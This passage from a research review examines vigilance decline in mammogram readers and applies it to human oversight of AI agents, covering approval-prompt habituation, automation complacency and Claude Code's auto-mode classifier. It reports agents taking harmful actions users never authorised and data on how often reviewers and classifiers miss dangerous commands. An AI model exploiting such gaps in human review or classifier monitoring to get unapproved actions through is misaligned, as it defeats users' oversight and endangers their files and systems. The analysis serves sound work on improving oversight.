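Most theories attribute the decrement to either overload or underload. In overload theories, watching is hard work that drains mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. In underload theories, it is so dull that the mind wanders. Breaks should help in either case. Performance suffers on fast, memory-heavy tasks, which supports overload, but improves with a phone call, which supports underload. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain everything.

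Detections could also decline because people's expectations change, even if they aren't tired or bored. People tend to start a watch expecting more targets than there are, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this as a major cause of the decline.

### Does sensitivity fall, or does the threshold rise?

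If expectation is the cause, the decision threshold should rise while sensitivity stays the same. Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a higher threshold and Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported lower sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets reviewed about 30 further studies and found that the threshold almost always rose and that sensitivity often did not change. Where sensitivity fell, it fell by about 20 per cent.

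The dispute has lasted partly because people in vigilance experiments give so few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that false alarms already near zero cannot visibly fall, so a higher threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a watcher reports 90 per cent of targets and one in 1,000 non-targets, then raises her threshold until she reports only 75 per cent of targets. Her true d′ is about 4.4 throughout. In a session with 200 non-targets, however, she will probably give no false alarms before or after the change. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers often substitute half a false alarm. The measured d′ then falls from 4.1 to 3.5, although her sensitivity has not changed.

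In 2016 Thomson and colleagues tested this with words. Participants watched for the names of four-legged animals. For one group all the other words named everyday objects, while for the other a few named animals without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these near-matches, the threshold for responding rose but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored much of the earlier literature.

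McCarley and Yamani then measured detection at several signal strengths and found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses, in which a person fails to respond to even an obvious signal. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset, evidence for lapses replaced the evidence for lower sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another recent review, cites work suggesting that threshold shifts explain much of the decline. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but don't think all of them should be dismissed.

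Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task in which most images stay on screen for 0.8 seconds and the targets for 1.12 seconds. Performance declines within about three minutes, so researchers could repeat the task many times and collect enough false alarms to separate the two measures. The distinction matters to an employer because a reviewer with a raised threshold still notices a doubtful item but lets it pass, while a reviewer whose attention has lapsed will approve anything.

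### A trial in English breast screening

In England, two experts, called readers, separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast x-rays) and say whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The two readers usually work through each batch of about 35 women in the same order. If both readers' performance declines during a batch, they will perform worst on the same women's mammograms.

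In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) proposed a simple remedy: one of the two readers would read each batch in reverse order. Based on earlier records, they expected this to find one more cancer for every 2,000 women. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. The control group included batches that both readers read backwards, so a reader working backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

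The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report that readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 per cent in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (interval −0.02 to 0.04). Recalls and disagreements between readers did not change either. Most centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden an effect, but the 16 centres that concealed it had the same result.

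Despite its size, the trial was a fairly weak test of the vigilance decrement, because the second reader already finds many of the cancers the first one misses. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women have cancer, that a reader finds 90 per cent of cancers in the first half of a batch but only 80 per cent in the second, and that the panel never rejects a cancer that one reader has found.

- **If readers miss cancers independently,** two readers working in the same order find 99 per cent in the first half and 96 per cent in the second, an average of 97.5. Working in opposite orders, they find 98 per cent throughout. The gain is 0.05 cancers per 1,000 women.
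- **If readers miss the same difficult cancers,** the second reader adds nothing when both work in the same order, and together they find 85 per cent. Working in opposite orders, they find 90 per cent, because one of them is always fresh. The gain is 0.5 per 1,000.

The interval extends to a gain of 0.4 per 1,000, so the trial excludes the second case but not the first. The trial could have missed a serious decline in each reader. The batches also lasted only 20 to 30 minutes each.

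### Two hundred women without a break

The trial's software had recorded the time of every decision, which allowed a more direct test. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used these records to follow 360 experts as they read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Many experts had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers counted only gaps of at least 20 minutes as breaks. They compared decisions by how many women's mammograms the expert had read since the last break, up to 200. They used only first readers' decisions, which nobody else's opinion could have influenced.

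They also had a good measure of misses. Screening detected cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. Some of those later cancers will have grown after the screening, but the rest were present at the time and were missed. Together the two groups make up about 1 per cent of the women, the same as the share of targets in Mackworth's clock test, so rarity alone cannot explain why the two studies had different results.

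Cancer detection did not fall significantly. For every five more women an expert had read, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, or 40 steps of five, this compounds to 0.92, or about 8 per cent fewer cancers detected, with an interval from 21 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. The study is strong evidence against a drastic decline over some two hours of reading, but it does not rule out a modest one.

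The share of women experts wanted to recall fell from 4.66 per cent at the start of a session to 3.99 per cent by the 40th woman and 3.24 per cent by the 200th. Their average time per woman also fell, from 74 seconds at the start to 55 by the end. Nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms, so the share of correct decisions rose.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate what this could mean for a country that screens 2 million women a year. The recall rate falls from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, a drop of 1.42 percentage points, which would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled each year. The higher rate would produce 44 per cent more recalls than the lower one.

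This is an upper limit, because not every woman can be the 200th in a session. If the recall rate falls in a straight line between the published points, it averages about 4.3 per cent over a session of 40 women and 3.75 per cent over a session of 200. Changing from sessions of 40 to sessions of 200 would therefore avoid roughly 11,500 recalls, fewer than half the headline figure. These recalls are one reader's recommendations, and the second reader or the panel would overrule some of them.

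### What reversing the order rules out

A fall in recalls could also come from the women rather than the experts, if those with harder mammograms tended to have early appointments.

In the reversed batches, one expert started with the first appointment and the other with the last, so they assessed the same women in opposite orders. Recalls fell through the session for both experts, and both became faster. If differences between the women had caused the first expert's recalls to fall, the second expert's would have risen, so the change must come from the experts. None of the court or hospital studies could rule out a changing mix of cases so directly. However, the published comparison covers only the first 60 women of a 200-woman session.

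Differences between experts could also have explained the fall in recalls. Late positions would contain mostly decisions by experts who worked in long sessions, and those experts may have been quicker and less inclined to recall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions above a certain length, so that the same experts supplied both the early and late decisions, and found that recalls still fell as the sessions went on.

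However, the experts chose when to stop, and one who felt tired after reading 50 women's mammograms could take a break. The data for the 200th position therefore come only from sessions in which the expert chose to continue that long. The results support letting experts work for two hours if they wish, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend. They are weaker evidence about the effects of requiring everyone to work that long.

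### Norway's small decline

The Norwegian and English screening studies found almost the same fall in cancer detection over roughly a hundred readings, but the fall was statistically significant only in Norway. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Detected cancers fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth position after a break to 3.8 at the hundredth, a drop of 5 per cent. The English estimate implies a drop of about 4 per cent over the first hundred women.

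| Position since last break | English recall rate | Norwegian false-positive rate | Norwegian sensitivity (share of known cancers flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (England), 10th (Norway) | 4.66% | 5.4% | 88.6% |
| 40th | 3.99% | 5.1% | 88.0% |
| 100th | 3.69% | 4.6% | 86.9% |
| 200th | 3.24% | 3.9% | 84.8% |

A rise in the threshold is enough to explain the Norwegian figures. The d′ calculated from them is 2.83 at the tenth position and 2.80 at the 200th. The radiologists could tell healthy from suspicious images almost equally well throughout, but they wanted more evidence before flagging one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found no matching change in d′ and favour the same explanation. The fall in English recalls corresponds to a threshold rise of about 0.17 standard deviations. If English experts began by catching 81 per cent of cancers, a rise of that size would reduce this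 to 76 per cent, a relative fall of 6 per cent, which is close to the estimate of 8 per cent.

Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues knew about a missed cancer only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so their figures overestimate sensitivity at every position. They also could not reverse the order of cases. Radiologists detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, which suggests that some centres put suspicious cases first. The researchers left those positions out of their main analysis, but a weaker tendency to put suspicious cases earlier in the rest of the batch would still look like a decline.

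They suggest batches of about 60 to 70 women, based mostly on laboratory research that found a decline at 20 to 30 minutes, not on a turning point in their own data. Their estimated sensitivity falls by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten women, both before and after the 60th. They fitted a smooth trend, so their model could not have detected any turning point.

Breaks also affected the threshold for recall. In England, experts initially recalled 5 per cent of women after at least eight hours without reading, compared with 4.7 per cent when any gap of 20 minutes or more counted as a break. Breaks seem to make experts more suspicious again, especially long breaks. In breast screening, this suspicion mostly leads to more false alarms.

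### Where performance did fall sharply

Radiologists have done much worse in some experiments. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which radiologists and other qualified readers examined test sets with many abnormal cases. Two of the studies were similar enough to combine.

| Cases in a session | Change in share of abnormal cases caught | Change in share of normal cases cleared |
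|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| 60 x-rays for broken bones | −1 (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest x-rays | −8 points | +5 (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | +3 (not significant) |

The CT result is by far the largest, and that study was also the most like a laboratory vigilance task. Each scan's 20 images scrolled past at a fixed speed, so radiologists could not look longer at anything doubtful. The share of abnormal scans that they rated as certainly normal rose from 10 per cent in the first 25 scans to 41 per cent in the last 25. They were apparently not seeing the nodules at all, which a rise in threshold cannot easily explain.

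Fixed speed may not be the whole reason. The session was also one of the longest, and the study used only a few case orders, so harder scans may have come late. None of the six studies was designed to measure a decline. A newer reading test with breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, found that accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch. An MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, so a safe number of cases for one kind of reading may be too many for another.

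Evidence from working radar operators is thin. A 1944 wartime report found a decline after 30 minutes in operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes in those searching for aircraft, but did not say how many people took part. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau and colleagues, 1995) studied people who identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the study mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. With so few people, it could have missed a small decline. The only other field study Taylor-Phillips and colleagues identified was of baggage screeners, and it found no difference in detection between 20-minute sessions and longer ones of up to an hour.

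### From mammograms to AI output

People who check AI systems are in a position that human-factors researchers have studied for decades. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes how automation turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. AI reviewers may behave more like Mackworth's participants or more like the English experts, depending on the work they do.

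A draft message or a code change stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, as a mammogram does. The screening studies are therefore a better guide to this kind of review than the clock test, and they give little support for the claim that detection drops within fifteen minutes. But a manager who demands 60 decisions an hour takes away some of the reviewer's control over the pace, even if each item waits for an answer.

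Watching an agent work is more like the clock test. Actions appear at the agent's speed, and the user has to stop a harmful one before it takes effect. She may also have to compare each action from memory with an instruction she gave an hour earlier. The laboratory findings and the CT result therefore deserve more weight here. Making the agent wait for approval before risky actions would keep the signal in front of the user until she responds, though too many requests bring the problem of habituation.

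Mammogram readers in England have formal training, must read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, and take an annual test. People who let an AI agent book travel or tidy a folder usually have no such preparation. A clinician checking AI drafts is in between, since she knows medicine but may have little practice spotting a language model's mistakes. The screening studies cannot show how much expertise matters, because every reader in them was qualified.

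Experts who read mammograms know that missing a cancer could cost a woman her life. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this motivation may be one reason why experts sustain their performance better than laboratory volunteers, but they had no unmotivated experts for comparison. The stakes are not always as clear to people overseeing AI. A doctor approving a prescription knows what is at risk, but a user asked to approve an unfamiliar command may not, and a data labeller seldom learns which model her ratings will train.

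About one woman in a hundred in the English study had cancer, so the study provides little evidence about review tasks where errors are much more common or much rarer. An AI system that drafts text may make a mistake in one output out of ten, while an agent may propose something dangerous once in several thousand actions. If reviewers' expectations raise their threshold for flagging an error, the rise should be greatest where they see the fewest errors. The low-prevalence effect would add further misses from the start of a session.

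Breast-screening readers in England get feedback on their decisions. When they recall a woman, further tests show whether they were right. Every month, centres also review cancers that appeared between screenings, and readers compare their results with those of their peers. A programmer gets similar feedback when an approved change breaks the product, if anyone traces the fault back to the review. In other kinds of AI review, a wrong approval may never be discovered. Mackworth's experiments give a reason to worry about this, because feedback was one of the few things that stopped his participants' performance from declining.

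The comparison with screening is therefore strongest for specialists, such as some clinicians and programmers, who check finished work at their own pace and find out about their mistakes. It is weakest for people who supervise a running agent in a field they do not know.

Even where the comparison is good, a reviewer's threshold for flagging errors may rise. Suppose she catches 80 of 100 planted errors at the start of a session, and her threshold then rises by 0.17 standard deviations, as it did for the English experts over 200 cases. She will then catch about 75. The English experts recalled many healthy women early in their sessions, so a higher threshold had an obvious benefit. A reviewer who already approves too readily has fewer false alarms to eliminate, and the harm from extra misses may outweigh the time she saves.

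## Habituation to approval prompts and over-trust in AI

A reviewer who is used to an agent's prompts (habituation), or who trusts the agent because it has usually been right (automation complacency), may check poorly even when not tired.

An approval log would look much the same if she were tired, but different things should make her careful again.

| Cause of poor checking | After a night's rest | After a change in the prompt's appearance | After the AI makes a visible error |
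|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Checking recovers | Little change | Little lasting change |
| Habituation | Checking partly recovers | Checking recovers | Little change if the prompt still looks the same |
| Automation complacency | No change | No change | Checking improves until the AI has rebuilt its record |

These are only tendencies. An unfamiliar dialogue box may briefly make a tired reviewer more alert, and a disastrous mistake by the agent would make almost anyone read the next request. Still, a reviewer who is careless every morning, reads a redesigned prompt closely and ignores news of the agent's mistakes is probably habituated.

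### Repeated security warnings

Much of the research on habituation to prompts concerns computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, too soon for fatigue to be the cause, and fell further after that. But a weaker brain response to a familiar image does not prove that people missed what the warning said.

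In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five days. Each day, they lay in a scanner and saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with other images. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed at each showing, for example by turning red or shaking. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points at which a person's eyes come to rest on an image.

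Participants looked less closely at both kinds of warning as they were repeated. With each repeat, the number of fixations fell by about 0.31 for unchanging warnings and about 0.20 for changing ones. Both kinds appeared in random order in the same session, so participants were equally tired when they saw them, and tiredness cannot explain the difference.

Fixations on the average warning fell by about 0.76 over a day's four showings, then rose by about 0.37, roughly half the drop, by the next day. Over the five days, average fixations fell from 9.1 to 7.4.

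Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment that measured what people did as well as where they looked. Every weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students never to install an app with any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card.

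At first, students refused 87 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76 per cent. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is probably too few to cause fatigue.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Both groups could have learned this, but the fall was only 11 points in the group with changing warnings. The other 21 points of the 32-point fall apparently depended on the warning's appearance.

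Students in the field experiment also recovered somewhat after a break. After a day or more without warnings, their odds of refusing a forbidden app were about twice as high. This result was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the recovery did not stop the decline over the three weeks.

Requiring people to interact with a prompt's contents can also make them less likely to habituate to it. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked people to respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed some of its text. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change was only a third as high after many repetitions as after few. Some designs that delayed people from closing the pop-up also became less effective with repetition, but two that made people interact with the changed text did not.

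For an AI agent, this might mean asking the user to type a folder's name before it is deleted. Users would find that unbearable a hundred times a day, so it suits only a few serious requests.

### Alerts in medical records

Doctors have dealt with frequent software prompts for much longer than users of AI agents have. Their record systems warn them about drug interactions and remind them about vaccines and tests, and they dismiss most of these messages. Hospitals call this problem "alert fatigue", a term that, like "approval fatigue", leaves the cause unclear.

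Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two causes of alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, their name for habituation. They analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

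Clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept reminders for each extra reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also about 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients a year were no less likely to accept reminders.

This counts against a simple link between workload and ignored alerts, but it is little evidence about tiredness, because a yearly total of visits does not show whether a doctor was at the start or the end of a long day. The results on repeated reminders do not prove inattention either, since a doctor who considered and rejected a reminder in March has good reason to reject it again in May.

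If clinicians become habituated to each new reminder, they should accept it less often over time. Ancker and colleagues found no such decline, but they could test only six new reminders with 46 clinicians. Those clinicians may already have been used to the format, leaving little room for further decline. The researchers also cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The clinical evidence for habituation is therefore weaker than the evidence from security warnings.

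Clinicians dismiss many alerts for good reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, is too general or concerns a known exception. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of painkiller alerts based on patients' genes, found that each additional alert made an override more likely. Clinicians were more willing to accept an alert when more than 409 days had passed between prescriptions. This could reflect recovery from habituation, but the researchers suggest instead that doctors have less reason to change a drug that a patient has recently taken without trouble.

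Clinicians also respond very differently to different levels of alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered its highest level of alert, 54 per cent at the middle level and 1 per cent at the lowest. The highest level may have prevented doctors from continuing, so the other two are better evidence of how doctors chose to respond. General exhaustion would not produce such a large difference between those two levels, though the middle-level alerts also concerned more serious problems.

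### Trust in a system that is usually right

In the best-known experiment on complacency, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. One task was to watch an automatic system and catch the faults it missed. People caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did much better when watching the system was their only task.

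Divided attention matters for AI agents because the user has usually delegated a task in order to do something else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) refers to the same line of research in discussing why developers may pay little attention to an agent's requests. If divided attention is the cause, doing one thing at a time will help more than rest.

Complacency means checking less than the risk justifies. It is harder to identify than habituation because checking a reliable system less is often sensible, and few studies measure the risk. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Other accounts suggested that people sometimes check less without noticing at the time.

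The nearest evidence on how complacent reviewers of AI agents respond to visible errors is a survey of 203 developers that Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such problem. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long the developers had used agents. This is the opposite of what we would expect if visible errors made complacent reviewers more careful.

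But hearing about a problem is different from losing a day's work to one. The survey also questioned each person only once, so it could not show whether anyone's habits changed after an error. A better test would follow the same people before and after their own agent made a mistake.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why most users would no longer approve each action themselves. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any it flags as dangerous.

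Anthropic reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and says this suggests many were clicking by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 970, or 97 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and approves 97 per cent at random has the same approval rate, but lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful requests.

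The share of requests that deserve refusal is probably small. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. Even attentive users would approve nearly all such actions.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This fits habituation, because each plan is new while permission prompts look much alike. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a developer may prefer another approach but has little to disagree with in a request to run a routine test. The rejected plans show that users do refuse some things, but not that they would refuse a dangerous command.

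Anthropic paid an outside company to recruit 1,053 testers for a coding study. A chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes them as developers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

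Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The fall in the blocking rate from 17 to 5 per cent is large, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals, or 4 per cent. If all testers had blocked the command at the early rate, about 179 would have done so instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it.

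Habituation could still explain some of the other 96 per cent, since testers who had clicked through such prompts for months at work would have started the session with the habit. Some testers may not have recognised the danger. But the numbers do show that keeping sessions short would not have solved the problem in this test.

The low stakes may have mattered most. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They may have thought that approving a destructive command there was harmless and that refusing it would probably delay the task. People protecting their own files might do much better.

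Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported a decision about the company's own product. Another team should repeat the test, preferably with people working on something they care about, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to dismiss the figures.

The decline is harder to interpret than the overall result. Anthropic does not report choosing at random when the command appeared. If the timing depended on how a session went, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it. The block rate could then fall without any tester becoming less careful. For example, if careful testers block 25 per cent of dangerous commands throughout and hasty ones block 5 per cent, an early group in which 60 per cent are careful would block 17 per cent. If only hasty testers were left after 50 prompts, the late group would block 5 per cent.

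Even if individual testers did get worse, the study cannot show why. It did not test the effect of scheduled breaks, redesigned prompts or learning that the agent had made an error. It also does not report how many safe requests testers refused, so its results cannot distinguish testers who became more willing to approve any request from testers who became worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

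Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

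That may be a reasonable way to work, but most interruptions were probably not about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Code review leaves a public record, so researchers can follow the same people for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

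| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer formally requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since half of the reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer over the whole period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, because approvals rose while comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before.

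But better code would produce the same pattern. A reviewer who is happy with a change has less to say about it than one who wants corrections. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and the companies behind the main agents updated them during 2025. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The changes did not get smaller, and reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Each reviewer's growing experience also predicted approval better than the date did, though the two are hard to separate because they rise together.

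Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median delay rising from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes were waiting in a longer queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. But the records show only when a review arrived, not how long anyone spent on it.

A second analysis of the same reviewers fits less well with habituation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments and found no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or practical suggestions. Comments also stayed at about 17 or 18 words, so words per review fell because reviewers left fewer comments. This is some evidence that reviewers who commented were still reading the code. Those who had stopped reading would probably have left no comments, so the analysis would have missed them.

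Even in their latest reviews, these people approved fewer than half of the changes, far below the 97 per cent approval rate for permission prompts. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, not refusals. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between how the same people reviewed code and actions. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

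The survey relies on developers' own accounts, and "at least one kind" out of seven is an easy threshold to meet. Only 21 per cent often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files without a close look. But the survey gives a useful reason not to treat carefulness as a fixed trait or as something that simply runs out during the day, because the same person can examine code closely and still approve the command that produced it with little scrutiny.

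Other recent experiments are useful for designing review but not for judging the effect of time on task. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors when they checked a long log of an agent's steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, too few to reveal much change over a session. None of these studies followed data labellers.

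Models in which review gets worse as requests increase, such as the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), assume the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measure it.

### Sending fewer requests

If people habituate to prompts, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. How much this helps depends on what happens to the requests users no longer see.

One way to reduce approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent.

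The tester study suggests that fewer prompts would achieve little through better attention alone. A user who sees 16 prompts never reaches the fiftieth, so at best she performs like the testers early in a session, who blocked only 17 per cent of dangerous commands. A sandbox helps more because a bad command inside it can do little damage, provided that someone has set it up correctly. Anthropic's earlier post notes that each new capability needs configuring and that internet access breaks the isolation.

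Medicine offers some direct support for fewer prompts. Suppose that a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them, or 0.60 per visit. If each extra reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30 per cent, as in the data from Ancker and colleagues, the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit with four reminders and 0.49 with five. Beyond about three reminders, adding more would therefore reduce the total number accepted. However, the comparison is between different clinicians, and those with more reminders may also have received less useful ones.

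*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them unimportant. After the hospital redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75 per cent, clinicians accepted it more readily. About four of the original 48 alerts mattered. If the redesign kept all four, they would make up a third of the remaining 12, so acceptance should rise even if nobody pays closer attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, says that several proposed remedies for alert fatigue have been shown only to be feasible at single sites.

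Users of AI agents often reduce prompts by choosing "always allow", which removes the check but not the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The researchers call this decision fatigue, but a rested person might make the same choice to save time. The reports also cannot show how risky the choice is, because they cover only sessions in which something went wrong.

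Another option is to have users approve a plan instead of each step. A plan gives them something more meaningful to judge, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do judge it. But a plan to "clean up old branches" may not reveal that the agent would delete them from a shared server, so plan approval would need a further check on any step that goes beyond what the user agreed to.

Auto mode gives most of the checking to a classifier. In the tester study, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked six of those. Adding the decisions of all 1,053 testers to the classifier's would therefore have reduced the number of dangerous commands approved only from 116 to 110, although the testers might have been more careful if they had seen only the doubtful cases.

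The classifier performs less well on mistakes that real agents have made. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

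A classifier could also make complacency worse. A user who knows that software has already checked everything may assume that any request she sees is safe. Auto mode can return control to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but Anthropic has not reported how well people judge the requests they see at that point.

The prompts that remain need to show the user what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Even a well-rested user would not find such a prompt clearer. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. The changes may have given them something concrete to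 examine, or these developers may have been more careful people.

It may also help to have someone other than the user review an agent's actions, because the user wants the task finished and each refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. This is practical for a payment or a change to a hospital's records, but hardly for every command in a programming session, so designers would first have to reduce the number of requests.

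## Mandated rest breaks, short sessions and task rotation

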